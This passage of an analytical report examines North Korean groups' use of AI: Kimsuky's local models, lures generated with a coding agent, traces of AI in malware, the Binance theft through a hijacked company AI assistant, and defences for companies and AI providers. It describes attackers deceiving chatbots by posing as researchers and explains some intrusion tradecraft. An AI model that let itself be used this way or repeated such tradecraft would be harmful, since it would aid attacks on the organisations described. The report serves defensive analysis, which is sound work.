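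That may be why Microsoft reports both the use of agents and continued human control. A person can choose the target and the purpose, hand a tedious search to ARTEX, and take over when it finds something. Microsoft rules out full autonomy, but the software could still make many of the small decisions.

### Models on Kimsuky's own computers

The most detailed evidence concerns Kimsuky, an intelligence-gathering team in the same bureau as Lazarus. In July 2025 it used deepfake images to attack a South Korean military-related organisation, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025). A year later, the South Korean security company Genians examined the group's working environment.

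Genians spent months studying the logs of a server from which Kimsuky controlled infected computers. The hackers also used the server to test malware, manage stolen data and learn about AI. The logs include the names of open windows, text from the clipboard and individual keystrokes. Genians does not explain why the hackers recorded themselves. The hackers most likely tested their spying programs on their own computers and left the results on the server.

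Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* dates the announcement to 10 August 2026. The main discovery was that Kimsuky had installed three programs for running language models on its own machines:

- **Ollama** downloads and runs openly available models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Genians found a pair of key files that Ollama creates when someone first starts it, so the hackers had at least opened the program.
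- **GPT4All** does a similar job and can also search the user's documents. Genians found the database that the program creates when someone sets up this search.
- **Msty** offers one window for both local models and online services such as ChatGPT. Genians found the installer and the component that runs local models.

The company that runs an online chatbot can record users' questions and close their accounts. A local model runs on the hackers' own computers, so no AI company can see what they ask it or ban them. But they need suitable hardware and can only use openly available models, the best of which are some months behind the best commercial ones.

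The document search could matter more than the chat. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Spies who steal ten thousand files have to find the few useful ones, which usually takes people who can read the language and understand the subject. With RAG, they could ask which files mention a particular missile.

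Genians suggests this use but did not observe Kimsuky doing it. The database shows that someone tried to connect documents to a model, but the documents could have been programming manuals. Genians also found the speech-recognition software Whisper, together with a Korean tutorial on extracting text from recordings. Kimsuky could use Whisper to transcribe stolen phone calls, but the evidence so far shows only that somebody there wanted to learn how it works.

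Much of the other material also suggests that the hackers were still learning. A folder hidden among the pictures held saved blog posts, such as a beginner's guide to machine learning in C#, and software libraries for building AI agents and connecting programs to OpenAI's models. Genians concludes that Kimsuky was researching how to fit existing AI into its own tools. It found no training data or other sign that the group was training its own models.

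### What the hackers typed

The logs also include some of the hackers' questions. One hacker wrote a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The hacker translated the question with Google Translate and pasted the English version into ChatGPT. Genians repeated the translation and got exactly the same English sentence as in the log.

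Another text was a request to search some material carefully for cryptocurrency wallet details, Gmail passwords and website registration records. It ended with a polite request not to do the work "haphazardly". The logs do not show anyone pasting the text into an AI service, as Genians acknowledges, but it reads like an instruction to a chatbot. If it was one, it would be a direct example of using AI to sort stolen data.

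Both questions were also useful for attribution. The second contained spellings that are normal in North Korea but not in the South, and the writer kept them when going back to correct other mistakes. Someone also searched for places to find Bitcoin users, so although Kimsuky is mainly an intelligence team, its members apparently have to think about money too.

The logs that revealed Kimsuky's local models also contain the question to ChatGPT and repeated use of Cursor, a commercial AI tool for programmers. At the time, Kimsuky was adding local models to the online services it already used. The local setup also left plenty of traces, although an AI company could not have found them. The pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 therefore goes too far in *THE OFFLINE TURN* by arguing that Kimsuky has removed the records that provide most of what is known about hackers' AI use by running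 models locally.

cyberwarrior76 is right that the discovery depends on one company. Genians has published file names, screenshots of the logs and the addresses of servers, which makes its account easier to check than most. But other researchers would need the logs themselves to repeat the analysis.

### A coding agent's name in the file

Genians soon had evidence from actual attacks. Its *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* examines 13 malicious files that Genians collected between 11 and 19 August 2026. Each was a Windows shortcut named and made to look like a financial or business document, such as an insurance bill, a customer record or guidelines for shops. When a victim opened it, a hidden script usually displayed a harmless document and installed malware in the background. The scripts fetched further instructions from GitHub, as TechHub did in FlashHole.

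The researchers downloaded 29 of the harmless documents. Many were copies under different names, and only 11 were unique. The metadata of four of these listed opencode, a free AI agent that writes code and produces files on request, as the program that created them. Ordinary office software would have left its own name there.

The text also revealed the use of AI. A guide to government loans offered companies up to 100 million won at 2% interest, followed by a note that the figure was a placeholder. Similar notes appeared up to nine times. The model had evidently marked missing details for someone to fill in, but nobody did.

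All four documents had the same creation time, exactly noon in Korea on 16 August. Genians takes this as a sign that a single automated process made them together. A script could also have written such a round time into the files as a fixed value, so the timestamp is better evidence of automation than of how quickly the agent worked.

The group made four other PDFs within about 18 minutes on 10 August, using a version of Chrome that runs without a window. Programmers use it to turn web pages into documents automatically. These PDFs looked better and had no leftover notes. Some shared over 80% of their text, with little more than the topic changed. Genians believes a language model wrote the original web pages, but an ordinary template would produce the same result, so AI use is much less certain here than for the opencode files.

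According to The Korea Times (2026), this was the first time Genians had detected signs of Kimsuky using AI coding agents in attacks. It is some of the clearest evidence of AI use by any North Korean group, because it identifies a specific tool and comes from files the group sent out. Metadata is easy to forge, but a hacker would have little reason to plant an AI agent's name there and also leave placeholders in the text.

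The hackers may not have needed AI's help with the lures, though. Three of the 13 files had a programming mistake and opened a document containing only the word "error", but their malware still ran normally. The infection started before a victim could judge the document, so a better-written one would mainly have delayed suspicion.

Genians and Microsoft both describe batches of PDF lures that North Korean hackers made in August 2026 and aimed at South Koreans, but Microsoft attributes its batch to Onyx Sleet and Genians attributes its own to Kimsuky. Two teams may have adopted the same method or shared a tool. The companies may also have seen some of the same files and attributed them to different groups, as security companies often do. Comparing the two sets of files would show which explanation is correct.

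### Code that looks as if a model wrote it

AI-written malware is harder to recognise than an AI-written document because the finished program does the same thing whoever wrote it, so researchers have to rely on traces left from when it was written. *Kimsuky targets organizations with PebbleDash-based tools*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist in May 2026, describes such traces in a Kimsuky backdoor called HelloDoor.

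HelloDoor contained messages that help a programmer follow what the program is doing, and some included emoji. Chatbots often add emoji to such messages to make them easier to read, but malware developers rarely do. HelloDoor was also the only Kimsuky program Kaspersky had found that was written in the programming language Rust. Language models are particularly useful to programmers working in a language they don't know well.

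Other messages contained mistakes, such as "decrytion failed" and "autorum failed". Language models rarely misspell common words, so Kaspersky thinks a person wrote these parts before or after using AI. HelloDoor supported only four kinds of command, while another Kimsuky backdoor from the same period, httpMalice, supported twelve. Kaspersky believes HelloDoor was at an early stage of development.

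Scripts usually preserve more evidence than compiled programs because they run from their original text. That text can include comments that explain the code. Compiling a program discards its comments, but they remain in a script unless the attackers remove them.

In January 2026, Check Point Research analysed a backdoor that KONNI, another North Korean group, had used against blockchain developers. It was written in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. The script was unusually tidy for malware and began with an explanation of what it did. Next to an identification number, a comment read "your permanent project UUID" (a UUID is a long, unique identifier). This wording suggests that a chatbot wrote the script, since programmers have no need to address themselves as "you" in their own code, and chatbots often use the word when explaining where to insert a value.

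Kimsuky has left similar traces in a malicious Chrome extension that automatically copies victims' Gmail data. Enki White Hat's *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia* reports Korean comments and emoji throughout the extension's code. The South Korean company found the extension while studying attacks on South Korean and Japanese targets in the first half of 2026.

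None of these signs is conclusive alone. Some programmers like emoji, and an attacker can copy AI-written code from a public website without using a model. The comment in KONNI's script is the most convincing sign because it is hard to explain otherwise, though it too could have come with copied code. The absence of such signs means very little, since removing comments takes seconds. Researchers will therefore find AI-written malware mainly when attackers are careless.

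### Developers and cryptocurrency owners

Several groups use AI in attacks on programmers. Programmers are attractive targets because those applying for jobs expect to download a project and run it as a test of skill, so the attackers only need to put malware in the project. Many programmers also have access to their employer's code or to cryptocurrency.

In April 2026 the security company Expel described one such group, which it calls HexagonalRodent. The same month, Coral Sleet began using its system for inserting malware into private GitHub repositories. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft thinks it highly likely that the group built this system with an AI development platform. If so, AI helped build a tool that the attackers reuse, and they need not use AI in each attack.

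AI use is less certain in the case of Sapphire Sleet, Microsoft's name for a group that overlaps with BlueNoroff. Microsoft believes the group probably used AI when it tampered with Rust software in August 2026. The malware assembled part of its code on the victim's computer, most likely to avoid detection, and was much better than the group's earlier work. AI could explain the improvement, but so could a talented new member or code from another North Korean team.

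Kaspersky's October 2025 account of BlueNoroff shows more clearly where AI helped in cryptocurrency theft, and describes two campaigns. In GhostCall, the attackers posed as investors, contacted executives on Telegram and invited them to a video call on a fake Zoom page. After a few moments, the page showed an error message about the sound or software and offered an update that contained malware. In GhostHire, the attackers posed as recruiters and gave blockchain developers a malicious project as a coding test, with a short deadline so that they would run it without checking it.

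In the GhostCall meetings, BlueNoroff played videos of earlier victims, whom it had secretly recorded through their own webcams. Because the footage showed real people, the group didn't need deepfakes.

AI played a smaller part. The attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve some of the profile pictures, and Kaspersky could tell because the image files still contained OpenAI's label. There is no such proof for the portrait in FlashHole. Kaspersky also found comments in BlueNoroff's data-stealing scripts similar to those it later saw in HelloDoor.

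### What each kind of evidence can show

These findings often appear together under headlines about North Korea "using AI", although they come from very different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and logs on the attackers' own machines | Kimsuky's local models | The hackers installed the software and opened at least some of it | Whether they used it in an attack |
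| An AI tool's name or label in a file | Kimsuky's opencode PDFs, BlueNoroff's profile pictures | A particular tool produced or changed something that the attackers used | How much people contributed |
| Habits of language models in code | HelloDoor, KONNI's backdoor | A model probably wrote part of the program | Which model, how much of the code, and for whom |
| File timestamps | Onyx Sleet's PDFs | Software produced the files in batches | Whether that software was AI |
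| Unusual speed or improvement | Jade Sleet's recruiters, Sapphire Sleet's malware | The group worked faster or better than before | Whether AI was the reason |

Software on an attacker's computer does not on its own prove that the attacker used it in an attack, since they may have tried it once and forgotten about it. Kimsuky's three programs for running AI models do roughly the same job, which suggests that the group was comparing them. It would have had less reason to keep all three if it already depended on one for its daily work.

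Several weak signs of AI use can make a stronger case together if they are independent. The opencode files have the tool's name, leftover placeholders and a shared timestamp, each of which would be surprising without AI. For Jade Sleet, how quickly the fake companies appeared and how varied they were are closer to a single sign, because both depend on how much work the group could do in a week.

Researchers' findings also depend on what data they can see. Most catalogues match Microsoft's Emerald Sleet with Kimsuky, although Kaspersky lists Ruby Sleet as the Microsoft name instead. If the usual match is right, the group with the best-documented use of AI ranks lowest on Microsoft's scale. Genians could read Kimsuky's logs, while Microsoft may have seen mostly its emails and malware, which would not reveal a model running on Kimsuky's own machines. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide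 to what Microsoft has observed, but small differences between groups may reflect how much Microsoft could see more than how the groups use AI.

There is more agreement about what AI has done for the groups. cyberwarrior76 compares two and a half years of disclosures from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Expel, and concludes that AI has made North Korean operations faster, more numerous and more polished, and has let less skilled people take part, but has not given the groups any ability they could not have got another way. ARTEX may become an exception. Microsoft describes it as an accelerator of existing work, which fits the pattern so far, but AI agents have improved quickly during 2026, and a large enough increase in speed can make it practical to carry out attacks that no team had the staff for.

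### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor. IntelFusions treats this as the same group as Jade Sleet, which Microsoft had just placed at the top of its scale for AI use. That ranking does not establish that AI made the theft possible.

Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps did not require AI. He attributed the change to the victim having AI rather than the attacker having it.

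TraderTraitor's earlier thefts support this argument. In February 2025, the FBI held the group responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They changed the software so that Bybit's staff saw a normal transfer while approving a different one. To carry out the theft, the attackers had to be patient, deceive an employee and understand the approval process well, and investigators could explain it without AI.

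Even if Segal's argument is right, the attackers may have used AI to prepare for the Binance theft. A group that Microsoft believes uses AI to research people and write to them would probably have done so before the sham interviews. Jade Sleet's fake recruiters in June fit the timing, but the group makes many such approaches, and the resemblance is not evidence that these led to the theft. Attackers can do this work without AI, though more slowly, so it is difficult to say how much difference AI made.

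An AI assistant needs access to a company's internal systems to do useful work. Hackers who hijack the assistant can use that access without having a good model of their own, and their requests may look normal because they come from software the company trusts. Lazarus had already abused trusted software in much the same way with Innorix Agent in SyncHole.

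## What defenders and AI companies can still detect and block

ML-KEM made the traffic between an infected computer and the attackers' server harder to read, but FlashHole still left signs in the recipient's inbox, on the computer and in the company's connection records.

SyncHole shows that strong encryption helps little against a defender who watches the computer. One of its backdoors, ThreatNeedle, created a fresh key for its traffic with Curve25519, an elliptic-curve method that nobody can break today. Kaspersky still found ThreatNeedle running in the memory of SyncHost.exe, a legitimate program that Cross EX had started. Kaspersky could have found it there even if it had used ML-KEM.

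| Stage | Possible signal | What traffic encryption hides | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and applicant | An unexpected link, or a candidate whose identity doesn't check out | Nothing | Check through a second channel |
| Security plug-in | An outdated version, or a plug-in that starts unrelated programs | Nothing | Update or uninstall it |
| Malware in memory | A trusted program loads an unfamiliar DLL or behaves oddly | Nothing | Monitor the computer |
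| Control channel | Unexpected or very regular connections to GitHub or Dropbox | The commands and replies | Limit which computers and programs can connect |
| Data theft | Unusual access to files or mail, or large uploads | The contents of the upload | Watch file access and outgoing traffic |

### Checking an applicant before opening the link

In October 2025, after the BlueNoroff attacks, Kaspersky advised organisations to guard against lures by verifying every new contact. It also advised confirming identities through another channel before opening files or links, because hackers may have taken over a trusted person's account.

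Checking an email by phone works well when it seems to come from a colleague or a known recruitment agency, because the recipient can call a number they already have. It is harder with a stranger's CV, where the only phone number may belong to the attackers.

Microsoft's advice, which IntelFusions summarises, is better suited to vetting strangers. Microsoft advises employers to check whether a candidate's phone number or social media profiles also belong to other accounts, and to speak to references by phone or video. It also tells them to be suspicious of anyone who can't appear on camera in several interviews, and to look more closely at workers supplied by staffing firms.

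These checks mostly target fake IT workers, who have to get through the hiring process. The FlashHole attackers probably needed only one visit to their page, so a later interview would not have stopped them. Personnel staff could instead open applicants' links on a separate computer without banking plug-ins, so there would be no CrossWeb EX to exploit.

Identity documents are also weak evidence. GitLab, which hosts software projects, found a North Korean team that had created at least 135 false identities. The team combined faces from different photographs, put the composite faces on fake passports, and submitted the passports to professional networking sites to get its profiles verified.

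GitLab also found one hacker's notes on a fake-recruitment campaign. The notes listed more than 1,000 people, of whom 209 had replied and 88, about two in five of those who replied, had infected their computers by running the malicious test project. The targets were programmers, who could have reduced the damage by running it on a computer with no access to their employer's systems.

Microsoft recommends its Safe Links and Safe Attachments features, which check links and attachments in email. These checks may miss a new page on a trusted service like GitHub Pages, especially if the page attacks only selected visitors.

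### Updating or removing the plug-ins

Updates can stop malware completely when it depends on a known flaw. In SyncHole, the program that spread through Innorix Agent worked properly only against version 9.2.18.496. Kaspersky found a second flaw in Innorix Agent before seeing any attackers use it and reported the flaw through KrCERT. The maker fixed both flaws in March 2025.

The SyncHole victims already had the newest version of Cross EX when Lazarus attacked them, so updating could not have protected them. Removing such a program protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet, which makes removal safer than updating on any computer that does not need the program. People who do need it should uninstall the old copy before updating, as AhnLab advised for CrossWeb EX.

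Employees often install the plug-ins themselves, so they may be missing from the company's list of approved software. An IT department could first search every computer for them, then keep them only on a few machines reserved for banking and government services. This would protect the people who read CVs, though the accounts department would still be exposed.

If a plug-in can't be removed, its behaviour can still reveal an attack. Cross EX normally runs with an ordinary user's privileges, but Kaspersky found it running with higher privileges in most of the SyncHole cases. Security software could raise an alarm when the plug-in runs with higher privileges than normal or starts a program unrelated to banking.

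### Watching programs in memory

Traditional antivirus software mainly looks for known malicious files. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software also records what programs do, such as which DLLs they load and which servers they contact. It can detect when a trusted program loads a DLL from an unusual folder, or when code running in memory matches no file on the disk.

The FlashHole malware tries to disable some of this monitoring, so companies should immediately send each new record to another computer, where malware on the first one cannot delete it. If a computer is still online but its security software stops reporting, that is a reason to investigate.

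Kaspersky recommends EDR and outside monitoring services, both of which it sells. The advice is still sound, and others who don't sell these products agree. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a company best known for website certificates, told TechNadu that defenders should focus on how programs behave and monitor the use of tools built into Windows.

Malware that runs in memory usually still needs a file to start it. *RemotePE* (Hu and Koomen, 2026) describes a set of programs that a Lazarus subgroup used against financial and cryptocurrency organisations. The first program, DPAPILoader, reads the second from the disk and decrypts it with a Windows feature that normally ties encrypted data to a particular user or computer. An investigator who copies only the encrypted file may therefore be unable to read it elsewhere.

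For the same reason, restarting a suspicious computer is a bad first response. Disconnecting it from the network cuts off the attackers and leaves the memory intact, so investigators can copy the decrypted programs and perhaps the keys.

### Deciding who needs GitHub and Dropbox

Blocking known malicious addresses does little against channels like TechHub's. IntelFusions' *State hackers lean on GitHub, Telegram and Discord* (2026) reports that AhnLab found North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups using ordinary online services in August 2026. These included GitHub, OneDrive and Google Sheets, which most companies allow.

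A company can still block each service on computers that don't need it. GitHub Pages websites and the GitHub interface that TechHub used have different addresses, so a firewall can usually tell them apart without decrypting the traffic. Personnel staff could therefore open a CV on GitHub Pages while the firewall blocked TechHub's connection. This would cut off one of the attackers' channels, but it would not stop the initial infection.

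Programmers do need the interface, so their employer could allow only browsers and approved development tools to use it. This rule is weaker because a malicious DLL runs inside a legitimate program and could inherit its permission. Dropbox is simpler to handle, because a company that stores its files elsewhere can block it entirely.

Timing can also reveal malware. SecurityBuzz's *How North Korean Hackers Turned GitHub Into a Spy Network* describes another North Korean campaign, in which infected computers sent information to GitHub every 30 minutes. People rarely work that regularly, or through the night, but some legitimate software does. A regular pattern is therefore a reason to check the program responsible, but it doesn't prove an infection.

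Connections to hacked websites are harder to detect because they look like ordinary browsing. Security products can, however, flag web addresses that have recently changed owners. In SyncHole, Lazarus apparently registered an insurance company's former address in February 2025, after it had been out of use for years.

### Signs of data theft

The press accounts of FlashHole describe no data theft, but Kimsuky's attacks in the first half of 2026 suggest what defenders might see at this stage. According to Enki White Hat, the group's scripts took mail from Outlook and Thunderbird and recorded keystrokes. A scheduled task regularly fetched new scripts from the attackers' server.

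The hackers also installed Chrome Remote Desktop and AnyDesk, two legitimate remote-control programs that antivirus software usually allows. An IT department that knows which remote-control program its staff use can treat any other as suspicious.

Defenders may notice a computer that suddenly sends out several gigabytes, even if the upload is encrypted. A spy can avoid this by sending only a few valuable documents, slowly. File access records may then be more useful, for example if they show a recruiter's account opening engineering drawings.

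### What happens when a platform closes an account

GitHub can close a repository to disconnect every computer that depends on it. When North Korean hackers targeted developers in an earlier campaign, GitHub suspended accounts, published technical details that others could use to find infections, and complained to the companies hosting the attackers' web addresses, according to Dark Reading's *North Korean Cyberspies Target GitHub Developers*.

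The attackers prepare for such losses. In FlashHole they had a reserve repository, as well as Dropbox and hacked websites. SecurityBuzz describes a network of coordinated GitHub accounts in the other campaign. Platforms can make new accounts harder to open, but the FlashHole attackers presumably registered theirs through hijacked mailboxes, which have a real owner and history.

GitLab reports that in 2025 it banned 131 accounts that were distributing North Korean malware, about 11 a month. It found them through its own searches and users' reports. In more than 80% of cases, GitLab hosted only a hidden loader that fetched the malware from another service, so GitLab could not remove the malware itself. It shared its data with other companies, which closed further accounts.

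One banned user appealed in October 2025, posing as the chief technology officer of a new cryptocurrency company. GitLab suspected that the hacker wanted to learn how it had detected the account, and gave no explanation. It later banned another account that used the same invented executive.

GitLab believes such bans have forced the hackers to hide their work better, but it still expected the campaigns to continue through 2026. Bans slow the attackers down and may expose connected accounts, but they are less useful against a team that needs only a few working accounts for a few chosen victims, as in FlashHole.

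Microsoft has acted on a larger scale, suspending 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts created by North Korean IT workers. It also notified customers whom the hackers had targeted or compromised. Those warnings may help a company that has already hired one of the workers more than the suspensions do.

A platform may also hold a record of the attack. The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026) reports an espionage operation with victims in 23 countries. GitHub's history of changes had preserved two years of the hackers' commands. If a platform saves such a record before closing the account, investigators may be able to identify victims who don't know they have been hacked.

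### What AI companies can see

The provider of an online chatbot can see what a hacker asks it. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts potentially linked to North Korean hacking groups. While asking for help with attacks on Macs, the users had revealed web addresses that hosted malware unknown to security companies. OpenAI passed the material on, and several security products began to detect it, which helped protect people who had never used ChatGPT.

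Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes North Korean IT workers using Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the work. Anthropic also blocked accounts linked to Contagious Interview, the fake-recruitment campaign that GitLab tracks, before the hackers could send any requests.

Google has observed activity closer to FlashHole. In January 2025 it reported that North Korean hackers had used its Gemini models to research targets and free hosting services, and to draft cover letters. In February 2026 it reported that UNC2970, a group that overlaps with Lazarus, had used Gemini to study defence and cybersecurity companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. That would help someone write a convincing job offer, though an ordinary recruiter might ask Gemini for the same information.

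Requests about malware are just as ambiguous. In September 2025 GitLab saw a North Korean developer use ChatGPT and Cursor to improve an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to understand. The developer posed as a security researcher and asked the AI to work out what the obfuscated code did. Real researchers routinely ask this, so a model that refused every such request would also hinder defenders.

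GitLab recognised the deception because it could see the developer's project and notes, while the AI provider may have seen only the questions. It would help if platforms and AI companies shared information, because an account that looks harmless to one may be obviously malicious to the other. GitLab had not seen the hackers use the resulting malware.

None of this works on a model that runs on the hacker's own computer, the setup Genians found at Kimsuky. Even removing the model from the internet would not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

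Even perfect enforcement by AI companies would probably not have prevented FlashHole. An openly available model can easily write a designer's portfolio or generate a portrait, and Lazarus managed without either for years. Bans matter more where the best commercial models are much better than the openly available ones, as they may be for finding new software flaws.

### Does AI help defenders too?

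Language models can explain unfamiliar code and suggest what a disguised program does, which is a large part of malware analysis. The developer in GitLab's case evidently thought analysts were likely to use AI this way, since otherwise there was little point in testing the disguise against it.

In August 2025, Microsoft published test results for Project Ire, an AI agent that analyses software without human help. The test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify. About nine in ten of the files the agent flagged as malicious were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malware among the test files. The test measured accuracy, not time saved, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

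An AI system might quickly explain how the suspected CrossWeb EX exploit works, but only if somebody records the malicious page or copies the computer's memory before the evidence disappears.
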